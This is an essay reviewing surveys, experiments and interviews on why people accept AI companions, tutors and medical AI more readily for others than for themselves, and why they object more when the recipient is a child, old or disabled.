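# Why acceptance of AI in place of human carers, teachers and doctors depends on who receives it

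## What is being accepted, by whom, and compared with what

Artificial intelligence now does some of the work of carers, teachers and clinicians. Companion robots talk to old people who live alone, chatbots deliver psychotherapy, and online programmes teach four-year-olds the basics of reading. People's opinions of these services depend on who receives them as well as how well they work. The same adult may refuse an AI therapist, approve of one for strangers who can't afford treatment, and object to one for a child. These differences matter because the people who decide to provide an AI carer are often not the people who will live with it.

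*To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) describes Jan Worrell, a widow in her eighties living at the far end of a peninsula on the Washington coast. She sometimes went several days without seeing another person, and her closest relative lived more than a hundred miles away. In the spring of 2023, firefighters brought her ElliQ, a robot that looks like a small reading lamp next to a tablet. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics designed it for older people. It starts conversations unprompted, suggests exercises and stores what its owner tells it. At first Worrell turned down its offers of games and jokes. Later she told the women in her yoga class that it had broken her heart when the robot went dark in a power cut. She said she worried that this made her simple-minded, and that the robot helped her.

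Worrell's own verdict, then, is a slightly embarrassed yes. Her relatives had been gently suggesting a care centre, or a house nearer to family, so for them the robot competes with a building full of staff. A regional nonprofit paid the subscription of about $700 a year for her and a few dozen others, and presumably wanted to know how many isolated people a fixed sum could reach. Someone with no stake in the matter, asked whether a machine should keep a widow company, may well picture a friend in the other chair and say no. The alternative can move a single observer's judgement too. Set against days of silence the robot looks like a gain; set against a weekly visitor who has stopped coming because of it, it looks like a loss. (Nobody in Saslow's account stopped visiting.)

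### Substitution and support

Substitution means that AI does the work in place of a human carer, teacher or clinician, so the recipient no longer deals with that person. Support means that AI helps a human who remains responsible for the recipient. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) uses three slightly different categories, which are replacement, mediation and augmentation. In mediation, one person cares for another through technology, such as a video appointment or a home monitoring system. In augmentation, a machine assists the worker, for instance by lifting a patient. Mediation and augmentation are both forms of support, since a person remains responsible for the recipient.

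It is hard to tell from the device alone whether it substitutes for human care or supports it. Fetterolf and colleagues list companion robots under both augmentation and replacement. The neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, interviewed by Desai (2026) in *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors*, called AI a "supplement" to human company but also an alternative for people living alone. Intuition Robotics' strategy chief told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, that the company is under no illusion that its robot ElliQ can replace human companionship, and ElliQ does let relatives call and send messages. But one user, Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in New York State, said of living with it that "it's like you have somebody living with you." The same robot supplements human company for a man whose daughter comes every day but replaces it for a man whom nobody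 visits.

Mental health care has the same problem. Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents*, distinguish chatbots that stand alone from chatbots that supplement a therapist. One kind of supplement is blended care, where therapist and patient decide together which parts the software will handle. Another is stepped care, where patients start with the least intensive treatment and move up only if it fails. If a chatbot handles the lower steps, a patient who recovers or gives up there may never have dealt with a therapist, even though clinicians are nominally in charge. Herbener and colleagues conclude that full replacement should wait for better regulation "unless no other options are available", an exception that could cover a great many people.

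### Beneficiary, proxy and payer

In care, teaching and medicine, one person, the beneficiary, often receives a service that someone else chooses or pays for. A proxy is someone who decides on the beneficiary's behalf, such as a parent, an adult child, an official, or a voter whose opinion a government consults. The payer may be the beneficiary or the proxy, but is often an insurer, a charity or the state.

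Fetterolf and colleagues give a vignette in which the split does harm. Isaiah is eighty, widowed and living with dementia, and he uses Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to play music. His son, who lives two hundred miles away, installed it to monitor him and feels reassured when the app shows that his father has been talking to it a lot. Isaiah doesn't understand that his son is monitoring him, but the care worker who comes three times a week does, and she feels that her employer is listening to her. A researcher who asked "the family" whether the device was acceptable would get the son's answer.

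The interests can also coincide. Fortune (2022) described Susan Tholen, a 66-year-old in Florida with a history of depression, who said "sign me up" when she had the chance to get an ElliQ. Her daughter in Maine worried about her living alone, and stories like hers helped persuade New York officials to buy 834 of the robots. Public money has become an important way of getting them into people's homes. The subscription costs $60 a month after a $250 enrolment fee, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, but ageing agencies in states including New York, Florida and Michigan have given the robots away in pilots. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reports that some states now subsidise such companions through public health programmes. An agency that gives out hundreds of robots will reach people who want one,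 as Tholen did, but also people who merely didn't refuse.

The sociologist Allison Pugh and Louis Kim, a former Hewlett-Packard vice-president now training for hospice work, discussed how far anyone can speak for the person receiving care on Beauty at Work's *Can AI Replace Human Connection?*. Their example was a grandmother in a distant care home whom hardly anyone visits. Pugh sympathised with the adult child across the country who wants something that would give "them some comfort", though it isn't clear whether "them" means the grandmother or the child. Kim warned against outsiders deciding what a robot is worth to the grandmother, who has six months to live and might say it was better than a human. Pugh accepted this for individuals but said she worried more when policymakers made that kind of judgement. Kim replied that the policymaker he had in mind had data on who was alone. That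 is a fair reply up to a point, but such data don't show what those people want.

### Three baselines

Any claim that AI care is good enough implies a comparison. The comparison may be with a skilled, patient professional who has time; with the person actually available, who might be tired, rushed or badly trained; or with no care at all.

People switch between these comparisons without noticing. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins observes that technical tests compare AI with the measured performance of real people, while debates about replacing doctors tend to compare it with an imagined physician who has an excellent bedside manner. Real doctors vary more than that. A paediatrician whom Pugh quoted in Time admitted that she doesn't invite patients to open up, because she is typing with one hand on the doorknob and has a morning of other families to see.

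Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* to try to settle what AI should be compared with. His test is whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do better than the best human able to help there. This standard covers two of the baselines at once because, as he writes, "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." Mollick was writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, and he thought AI could not yet handle education, health care or mental health well or safely. Models have changed a great deal since then, but his test doesn't depend on any particular model.

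The human care currently available is an awkward baseline because someone decided how good it would be. Pugh interviewed researchers who had built a virtual nurse to explain discharge instructions to low-income hospital patients, and most of the patients said they preferred it to a harried provider. National Catholic Reporter's *'The Last Human Job' probes our need for connection in professional spheres* reports that she responded by asking why the hospital didn't make its providers less harried. The patients' preference is evidence about the choice they had, but it doesn't show whether they would have preferred the virtual nurse to a human nurse with more time.

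Whether the alternative to AI is "nothing" also depends on what a person needs and how soon. Often it is literally nothing. Herbener and colleagues cite estimates that mental health professionals treat only 8% of people with depression in low-income countries and 33% in high-income ones. But a person without a professional may still have a sister, a neighbour or a priest to talk to, and a person with no one this week may be on a waiting list to be seen in three months.

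### What "acceptance" measures

Studies of public opinion use "acceptance" for answers to several questions: whether people would use the AI themselves, whether they would feel comfortable with it, whether it should be available to those who want it, and whether the law should ban it.

Suppose a pollster rings a woman of fifty whose widowed father lives alone. She lives with several other people and has no use for a companion robot, and the thought of her father chatting to one makes her uneasy. She also thinks the county should lend them to people who have nobody, and she would vote against a ban. These views are consistent, but a poll would count her as rejecting AI company if it asked only whether she wanted a robot herself, and as a supporter if it asked only whether the county should lend them.

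The questions require different degrees of acceptance. People who merely tolerate a service may oppose banning it, but to use it they must need it and prefer it to the available alternatives. A healthy respondent who says she wouldn't use an AI therapist may just mean that she isn't depressed. Suppose that 20% of a country's people would use an AI companion, 60% think it should be available and 15% want it banned. The first two questions differ both in who receives the companion and in whether respondents are judging a personal choice or a public provision, so the 40-point gap between them doesn't show that 40% of people accept for others what they refuse for themselves. To isolate the effect of the recipient, a study has to keep the wording fixed and vary only the person, for example by asking how comfortable respondents would be with an AI carer for themselves, for their mother and for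 a stranger's mother. It also has to say whether a human stays involved and what would happen without the AI. If it doesn't, respondents will assume a baseline of their own, and perhaps a better one for their mothers than for strangers.

Stated willingness is also a weak guide to behaviour, and can understate or overstate it. Worrell would have scored low in her first week with ElliQ and high later. Pugh recounts on Human Centered's *The Humanity of Connective Labor* that engineers told her their apps have trouble keeping users; people download an app, use it for a week and never open it again.

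### Pugh's three justifications

Pugh has done the most to sort out the arguments people give for automating this kind of work. Her book *The Last Human Job* (2024) is about what she calls connective labor, which means seeing another person, reflecting back what one has understood, and having that person feel seen. Therapists, teachers and primary care doctors do it, and she thinks it is a large part of why their treatment or teaching succeeds. She spent five years on the research, which Thomé's *The Irreducible Link* puts at around 100 interviews with practitioners, some of the people they serve and designers of AI systems, plus 300 hours of observation in clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. Stanford faculty introduced her to many of the engineers. Such fieldwork can show which arguments people use and how they use them, but not how many people hold them.

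Pugh heard three arguments for using AI in these roles. People often told her, sincerely, that it was "better than nothing", which compares AI with having no service at all. One engineer was building a virtual palliative care consultant, a virtual nurse and an exercise coach because low-income people have poor access to human ones. Pugh objects that the shortage is a political choice that better staffing could reverse.

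Most of the examples of AI being "better than humans" compare it with the human available, not with every human. Pugh tells of a doctor who had worked for years to win the trust of a low-income boy and his mother. Asked to help with his weight, the doctor told him to stop having so many sodas. He cried, and the doctor never saw him again. Engineers argue that a machine wouldn't have shamed him, and Pugh considers this their strongest case. An experiment supports part of it. Herbener and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which participants who believed they were talking to a computer felt less fear of disclosing things than those who believed a human was there. This part of the argument might hold even when the alternative is a good human, since a kind doctor can still judge. But Herbener and colleagues point out that someone who expects contempt and meets warmth learns something they may not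 learn from software. Pugh adds that computers are also used to judge people, for example when an insurer uses their data to set a premium, and that being seen means more when it comes from someone who could have thought badly of you.

"Better together" is an argument for using AI to support professionals. AI does the drudgery, or the thinking, and humans do the part that needs a human. The comparison is with the same professional working without AI, and the argument assumes that the time saved goes to the patient or pupil. Pugh doubts this. Many doctors are delighted with AI scribes, which write up their notes, but the chiefs of medicine she spoke to planned to use the freed hours to give them more patients. Each patient could then get no more of the doctor's attention than before, even though the doctor has better tools.

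### The puzzle

People tend to object most to AI care when the recipient is a child, old or disabled, and so may be less able to notice or refuse bad treatment. Yet officials and engineers most often propose it for these same people. Fortune (2023) reports that the average client of New York's ageing office is an 83-year-old woman on a low income with four to ten chronic conditions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Pugh's *An Inequality Of Being Seen* reported that nearly half of Utah's four-year-olds were in "virtual preschool", which its designers defended as better than nothing.

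People don't treat all vulnerable groups alike. Fetterolf and colleagues note an assumption that care technology should advance quickly for dependent old people but not for babies and toddlers, and they take it as a sign of how society regards the old. But the general pattern needs explaining. Objectors may be comparing AI with a good human while proponents compare it with having nobody, in which case much of the disagreement is about the right baseline. Or objectors may see a danger to these recipients that remains even when there is no one else to look after them.

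## Why people accept AI for others more readily than for themselves

People are more willing to let a machine diagnose an average stranger than to be diagnosed by one themselves. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported this in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which covers nine studies of how people choose between human and automated healthcare.

Most of the studies were about people's own care. Participants were less likely to use a service if a computer provided it, and they would pay more to switch from a computer to a comparable human than to switch the other way. But a better record could outweigh this preference. In three experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale between a human and a computer. When the computer had the better record, they preferred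 it on average, though less strongly than they preferred a human with the same advantage.

Longoni and colleagues attributed the resistance to uniqueness neglect, the worry people have that a machine will treat them as an average case and miss what is particular to them. They found that people who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

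In Study 8, the researchers told participants that the human and the computer were equally accurate, and varied who the patient was. Participants resisted the computer for their own care but not for an average other person's. *Notes on Longoni et al (2019)*, a set of reading notes by Xing, reports that they also resisted it when the other person was unusual. If so, the result isn't simply due to people being more relaxed about strangers, because participants objected on behalf of a stranger whom they expected a machine to misjudge.

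The word "average" matters a lot here because an average person loses little by being treated as average. Study 8 is therefore a good test of uniqueness neglect but a poor guide to how people feel about others they know, such as their own mother, whom few would think of as an average patient.

### Later tests

*Fine for others but not for me* (Hudecek, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a repeat of study 8. It was preregistered, meaning that the plan was recorded before any data were collected. The 266 participants judged a medical diagnosis and the recommended treatment. Some imagined that they were the patient, and others that the patient was an average person. The advice came from an AI, a male physician or a female physician, so there were six groups.

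Participants evaluated the diagnosis, the treatment recommendation and the risk. On all three, the effect of the source depended on whose case it was. They preferred the human doctors' advice for themselves but had no preference between the sources for an average person.

Hudecek and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people mark AI down more for themselves than for others, but weak evidence that they don't mark it down at all for others. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 44 people, and comparing two groups that small will reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The typical penalty for AI is much smaller, averaging 0.21 standard deviations in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 participants. The experiment could easily have missed a penalty of that size in the average person's case.

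*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* suggests that people also mark down AI advice when it is meant for someone else. In two preregistered studies, 2,280 people read scenarios in which patients sought medical advice. Everyone read the same advice, and only its supposed source varied. Participants rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from an AI. They also rated it lower when they thought a physician and an AI had produced it together. Perhaps a patient with a particular question seems less average than "an average person" does, which would fit uniqueness neglect. Or the larger sample may have detected a penalty that Hudecek and colleagues' sample was too small to detect.

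A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from a human, while bystanders, who only evaluated it, showed no significant preference. This main comparison doesn't show what people prefer when they choose for somebody else. A daughter who picks a care service for her father, for example, is a decision-maker by the meta-analysis's definition because she has to act on the advice, even though he receives the care.

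In *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI*, a University of Washington doctoral thesis submitted in 2025, Han (2026) modelled an experiment on Longoni and colleagues' work. Participants considered skin cancer screening by a human, an AI or both together. As in the earlier work, they were less willing to use the AI than the human. Their willingness to use the combined service didn't differ reliably from their willingness to use either alone. But they trusted the human most, the combination less and the AI least, and they were more likely to want a second opinion whenever an AI took part. These results cast some doubt on the 2019 finding that resistance disappears when a human stays in charge. Han compared providers rather than recipients, so the thesis doesn't test the result of study 8.

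### The support-adoption gap

These experiments measured how good AI care seemed to people. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether people wanted AI care, for themselves and for others. They surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Half the sample used a chatbot daily, but 72.5% had never used a robot.

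Each participant rated 12 scenarios, which combined four situations with three kinds of agent: a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a robot that a person operates remotely. In one situation, the agent notices that you are overwhelmed with work and suggests a break. In another, it alerts you that an elderly parent has fallen. In the other two, set in a hospital, the agent either gives directions to someone who looks confused or monitors a patient's emotional state and alerts the care team to distress. Participants were told to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, which should have removed most doubts about competence.

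For every scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with three statements: that they would actively seek out the service for themselves, that they would actively avoid it, and that they would be "glad the service existed for others who wanted to use it". Mathur and colleagues converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four. The support-adoption gap is the "glad for others" score minus the "seek for self" score:

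gap = (glad − 1)/4 − (seek − 1)/4 = (glad − seek)/4

Someone who is neutral about seeking a service (3) but agrees that it is good for others to have it (4) has scores of 0.50 and 0.75, a gap of 0.25. The mean gap across the survey was 0.20, a bit less than one step on the original five-point scale. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.23 across the 12 scenarios and was statistically significant in all of them. Willingness to seek the service ranged from 0.43, for a remotely operated robot that suggests a break, to 0.71, for a chatbot that reports a parent's fall.

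The quarter of participants who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest were, as a group, lukewarm about using the services themselves rather than opposed to it. They averaged 0.45 for seeking the services and 0.44 for avoiding them, both slightly below neutral, but 0.69 for being glad that others could have them. The quarter who rated their knowledge highest averaged 0.72 for seeking and 0.89 for gladness. The gap between seeking and gladness was therefore smaller in this group, at 0.17 compared with 0.24, perhaps partly because 0.89 leaves little room to go higher.

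Whether a support-adoption gap of 0.20 is large is hard to judge, because Mathur and colleagues didn't ask about any service without AI. Most people are glad that dialysis exists for those who need it, but few would seek it out themselves. A survey about dialysis would therefore find a large gap, but this wouldn't mean that people think dialysis is good enough for others but not for themselves.

The gap also depends on which question researchers use to measure support. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants judged whether various AI systems were acceptable to develop and to use. They rated use as more acceptable than development for every system except an AI telemarketer. This is compatible with the support-adoption gap, although it looks like the reverse, because approving the development of a technology is a bigger commitment than being glad that people who want it can have it. Someone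 might also wish that nobody had built a system and still use it now that it exists.

### Approval of a service is not approval of replacement

None of Mathur and colleagues' scenarios replaces a human carer. The hospital agent that detects distress alerts the care team, and the fall alert notifies a son or daughter. In the terms of the previous section, these are closer to support than to substitution. In the fall alert, the most popular of the four situations, it is also unclear whether the AI is for oneself or for someone else. The participant who would seek it "for myself" is the adult child who gets the alert, but the agent watches the parent.

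Participants were also responding only about "others who wanted to use it", so they were judging an extra option for willing users, whereas replacement takes an option away, sometimes from people who never agreed to the change. Suppose a county lends companion robots to isolated residents and then cancels its weekly home visits to pay for them. A taxpayer could be glad about the robots and furious about the cancelled visits, but her survey answer would be the same as if the visits had continued. When Mathur and colleagues asked for concerns in an open question, 16.5% of participants wrote that such agents might reduce, replace or distort human connection. Some of them may well have also given high scores for being glad that others could have the service.

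### Four explanations

The support-adoption gap and the results of the medical experiments probably have different causes. Of the four explanations, two fit the gap and two fit the experimental results.

One possible reason is that people don't need the service themselves, which Mathur and colleagues mention as a possible explanation for low willingness to seek it. People may also overestimate how much others need it. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023), a study of AI tools that help people communicate, participants expected others to use the tools more than they would themselves. The researchers suggest that people may think others have a greater need for the tools or better access to them. But participants also expected others to use the tools irresponsibly and weren't pleased that they would use them more, so believing that others need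 a technology isn't enough to make people glad that others have it.

Another is simple tolerance of other people's choices, which the survey's wording invites by specifying that the others want the service.

Neither a difference in need nor respect for other people's choices explains the results of the experiment by Hudecek and colleagues well. Participants judged a diagnosis in both conditions, so the need was the same whether the patient was themselves or an average person. Respect for a stranger's choices also gives no reason to rate her diagnosis more highly.

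Uniqueness neglect does explain that result, and research outside medicine supports it. In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, people underestimated how many others shared their moral profile. They also thought an AI would be less accurate about unusual profiles, so they expected it to get theirs wrong. If people make the same mistake about their health, they will see their own case as more unusual than a stranger's. In a meta-analysis described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people preferred AI only for tasks where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personalisation. MIT Sloan reports that the analysis covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants.

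The evidence that personalisation overcomes this reluctance is less clear. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, an American experiment, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. A promise that the clinic would listen carefully to the patient multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.27, enough to turn an even split into about 56%. Proof that the AI was more accurate than specialists multiplied them by 1.48, which would give about 60%. But the clinic's staff would do the listening, in a 45-minute interview, so respondents may have been attracted more by the human attention than by a machine that took account of their individual traits.

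The main rival explanation is psychological distance, which is how far away something feels in time, place or personal relevance. The theory behind it holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. The experiments in *Psychological Distance and Algorithm Aversion*, with 1,148 participants in the main set, found that people generally became more favourable to algorithms as a task felt more distant. Their confidence in the algorithm stayed about the same, while their confidence in human advisers fell.

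On this account, the gap between AI and human doctors narrows for strangers because people rate the human doctor lower. Uniqueness neglect implies instead that people rate the AI higher when the patient is ordinary. The difference matters for anyone who cites such findings in favour of AI care, because if distance is the cause, people who accept AI for strangers may not think well of it. They may just expect less from a stranger's doctor than from their own.

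The most likely explanation is that need and tolerance produce much of the gap between support and adoption, while some mixture of uniqueness neglect and distance produces the medical results. If the reading notes on study 8 are right about unusual strangers, that favours uniqueness neglect, but not decisively, because a stranger with distinctive features is also easier to picture and so may feel closer.

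### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would give every patient the same illness, so that need couldn't vary, and ask the same question about each one. The patient would be the participant, the participant's mother or a stranger. To separate the effects of uniqueness and distance, some of the strangers would have a vivid life story and an ordinary medical history, and others would have an unusual medical history and no life story. Participants would rate the doctor and the AI separately. Some would read that the patient had asked for the AI, and some would judge a new service without AI, such as a nurse-run telephone clinic.

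| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness neglect | People resist AI for the medically unusual stranger about as much as for themselves, and much less for the ordinary one, however vivid. |
| Psychological distance | Resistance is strong for oneself and one's mother and weaker for strangers who feel remote, mainly because ratings of the doctor fall. |
| Lack of personal need | The difference between self and others shrinks or disappears once everyone has the same illness. |
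| Tolerance | People accept AI for others mainly when the patient has asked for it, and do the same for the telephone clinic. |

If the penalty for AI is about 0.21 standard deviations for oneself and zero for a stranger, a study needs around 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about 16 times as many as in each group of Hudecek and colleagues' experiment.

The study should also vary whether the AI replaces the human doctor. Half the participants would read that the AI was added to the patient's existing care, and half that the patient would no longer see a doctor. If approval of AI for strangers were much lower in the second group, general support for making AI available would be a poor guide to what people think of replacing doctors with it.

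## Why people object more when the recipient is a child, old or disabled

People mind an AI doctor less when the patient is an average stranger than when they are the patient, but they seem to become stricter again when the stranger is frail. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* (Aymerich-Franch and Gómez, 2024) surveyed 1,092 European citizens about robots that help people mainly by interacting with them. Respondents accepted the robot less the more vulnerable they thought the recipient was.

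This correlation doesn't show what people are objecting to, but other results from the survey offer a clue. Of the 26 robot functions in the survey, respondents found two especially threatening, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Paper on public perception of robots in healthcare* (2024). These were triage, in which the robot takes a patient's measurements and ranks how urgent the case is, and refusing people entry to a building, for instance because they had a fever. Respondents also accepted a robot that assisted a nurse or doctor more readily than one that replaced them. These results suggest that people dislike giving machines authority over patients, and a dependent patient has to give up more authority than an independent one. For example, a robot that keeps a healthy adult company can leave the decisions to her, but one that looks after a toddler has to decide whether his crying needs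 attention.

### European polls from 2012 to 2017

In the 2012 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular survey of public opinion, 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and disabled people. Only 34% wanted to ban them from education and 27% from healthcare, although most school pupils are children and many hospital patients are old. Respondents may have objected to the idea of robots providing "care" as much as to who would receive it.

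According to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012), people said they would feel very uncomfortable if a robot looked after their children or elderly parents, or even walked their dog. A later Robohub article puts the share who were uncomfortable about children or the elderly at almost 90%. Some of this discomfort probably came from unfamiliarity, since 87% of respondents had never used a robot. The interviewers' description of robots, quoted in Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), probably added to the discomfort. Its examples were a co-worker on a factory floor, a robot cleaner and a machine for search and rescue, and people had good reason not to want one of those looking after a child.

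The 2014 and 2017 surveys asked how comfortable people felt, on a scale from 0 to 9, about robots providing "services and companionship to elderly and infirm people". The average was 3.44 in 2014 and 3.34 in 2017, well below the midpoint of 4.5, though Juretzki, in *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, called services to the elderly a "ray of hope". These answers can't be used to tell whether opinion had softened since 2012, because the question left out children and didn't mention a ban.

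Those averages look less negative when compared with people's answers about themselves. In 2017 the average was 4.17 for having a robot's help at work, 3.19 for having a robot operate on you and 2.87 for riding in a driverless car. Europeans were about as uneasy about a robot operating on them as about a robot keeping an old person company, with a difference of only 0.15 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Surgery is much more dangerous than company, so something other than physical risk must be bothering people about the companion robot. It could be either the recipient or the nature of the job.

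### Is it the recipient or the job?

A survey could separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the job by keeping the job the same and changing the recipient, but the largest recent survey changes both at once. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 30,994 adult internet users in 35 countries. They were surveyed from 26 July to 29 August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements, and the table shows how many agreed somewhat or strongly.

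| Role | What respondents said they would do | Average of 35 countries | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | use "an AI generated companion to support me in day-to-day tasks" | 75.7% | 50.8% to 89.2% |
| Mental health adviser | use a service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0% to 85.9% |
| Teacher | "let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9% to 77.4% |
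| Doctor | "let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6% to 71.3% |

Only the statement about teaching concerns someone other than the respondent. Respondents were slightly more willing to let an AI teach their child than to let one diagnose them, so people aren't always strictest on behalf of a child. The recipient could still matter, though. A bad lesson is much less likely to kill than a wrong diagnosis, so people might have been far more relaxed about an AI that taught an adult.

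The wording also limits what the higher figures mean. Bournemouth University, where Yankouskaya works, announced that three quarters of people would use an AI chat tool "as a companion and a friend". But the survey statement described help with day-to-day tasks, which many respondents may have taken to mean something like a diary app. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that people could interpret the companion in various ways and that this may have inflated the figure. Likewise, agreeing to discuss a "minor" difficulty with a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to have one treat depression. In Britain, over half of respondents would use the companion and 41% the mental health service, but only about a quarter would accept the doctor or the teacher, which puts Britain at or near the bottom of the 35 countries for both of those roles.

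The answers about the child's teacher follow much the same pattern as those about the respondent's own doctor. Women were less willing than men by 13.7 percentage points for the teacher and 14.5 for the doctor, compared with 7.7 for mental health and 4.3 for the companion. Predicted willingness also rose with trust in online information. Between respondents one standard deviation below average trust and those one above, it rose from 38% to 62% for the teacher and from 30% to 55% for the doctor. The close match suggests that in both cases respondents were judging a machine doing a skilled professional's job, rather than feeling a separate instinct to protect a child. Many respondents presumably had no child at school, so for them the child would have been as hypothetical as the teacher.

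A Swiss survey instead kept the recipient the same, an older person, and varied the robot's job. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons*, reported telephone interviews with 1,211 adults in June and July 2023. Some 57.4% found it acceptable for a robot to connect the older person with relatives by making and taking calls, 49.5% accepted one that did household chores, and 49.0% accepted one that gave information such as the weather or news. Only 28.8% accepted a robot that listened and talked to the person itself, about half the share that accepted one for calls to relatives. The survey left out washing and feeding, where Wangmo and colleagues expect more resistance.

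Respondents over 65 were the age group least accepting of each of the four functions. They rated household robots 2.63 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.63 among people under 40. So the objection comes from older people too, not only from younger people guessing what they would dislike, although a healthy 70-year-old may not share the views of someone who depends on care.

The best predictor of acceptance was whether respondents thought the robot would reduce caregiving stress, which is mostly a benefit to the carer. This explained 46% of the variation in acceptance of practical help and 36% for companionship. These figures are probably too high because the questions overlap. Someone who finds a robot conversation partner unacceptable, for example, is unlikely to call it useful. Fear of robots and fear that they would replace human care together added less than 1% in each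 case. Wangmo and colleagues suggest that human care may matter less to people than we like to believe. But they added the fears to their model last, after usefulness and trust had accounted for any variation they shared with fear, so this is weak evidence that the fears are unimportant.

### Polls about children

American parents make a distinction similar to the Swiss one. Pew Research Center (2026) found that they mostly approve of teenagers using chatbots for information or fun, but not for emotional support or casual conversation. In the same survey, conducted in September and October 2025, only 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds had chatted casually with a chatbot and only 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one (Pew Research Center, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

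People object more firmly when asked about physical robots. TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot* reports a survey by the technology company Hexagon of more than 1,000 British adults and a similar number of children. Of the adults, 82% wanted humans to care for sick, elderly and young people, and 5% would choose a robot. Among the children, 79% preferred a human carer and 8% a robot, so in this survey the adults' preference matched the children's own. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist at Hexagon, thinks most people would say yes if asked whether technology should help them stay independent at home for longer. He may well be right, but that question describes a result nearly everyone wants and leaves out who, if anyone, would still visit.

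American polls about schools mostly concern AI as a tool for teachers and pupils. In the PDK poll of 1,005 adults in June 2025, support for teachers using AI to prepare lessons fell to 49%, from 62% a year earlier (Education Week, 2025). Support for pupils using it for homework fell from 43% to 38%. The bigger drop was for lesson planning, where the child may never use the AI and a teacher remains in charge. This suggests that some of the unease about AI in schools isn't about children dealing with it.

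How strongly parents seem to feel about AI in schools depends on the question, because they can favour a pause without thinking about AI very often. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* found 75% in favour of a pause and 25% against, with no undecided group. It followed New York City's decision to ban AI up to eighth grade for 2026–27 and to block companion chatbots for all pupils. But My School Choice's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* found that only 4% of parents named AI as their biggest concern for the coming year, compared with 38% who named school safety.

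*'Not Meant for Children'* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which six in ten adults wanted age checks for social media and gaming, and just over half wanted them for AI services and chatbots. Adults therefore don't single out AI as a danger to children either. None of these results compares a child with an adult in the same situation, so they can't show how much of the objection is due to the recipient's age.

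### A duty to be there

Interviews bring out people's reasons better than polls do. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) interviewed 20 Muslim adults in northern Israel who spent an average of 27 hours a week looking after a parent. The caregivers discussed Dahlia, an imaginary 70-year-old widow with diabetes and high blood pressure. Her three children get her a robot that does chores, fetches things, entertains her and reminds her to take her medicine.

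Eighteen of the 20 strongly opposed using such a robot for their own parent, even for a few hours. "A piece of metal doesn't take care of one's mother," one daughter said. They mainly cited duty, saying that their parents had raised them and that handing the work to a robot would be a way of abandoning them. But the interviewees suggested that if Dahlia's children couldn't manage, they should turn to a paid carer, a live-in foreign worker or a nursing home. A strict duty to provide the care oneself would rule these out too. The interviewees insisted only that a human being provide the care, preferably a relative.

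They also worried about how the robot would affect the family. One daughter predicted that Dahlia's children would rely on it, visit less and "slowly forget her". On this view, Dahlia would be worse off even if the robot did every task perfectly. Someone could in principle test this prediction of displacement, the loss of human care because a machine has arrived, by counting visits. The interviewees were positive about sensors, which monitor a parent without replacing anybody, so they did not dislike technology in the home generally.

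The figure of 18 out of 20 doesn't show how common this view is, because AboJabel and Abo-Rass recruited interviewees through social workers, day centres and personal acquaintance. They note that studies in East Asian and Western countries have generally found family carers open to robots. They also warn that interviewees may have given the answers their community expects. They describe an earlier survey of Israeli Jews in which people with a more collective outlook thought worse both of robot care and of the relatives who used it. A daughter who buys a robot for her widowed mother can be accused of neglecting her, a charge the mother wouldn't face if she bought it for herself. Some of the extra strictness people show on a parent's behalf may therefore protect their own reputation as well as the parent.

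### Objections of principle

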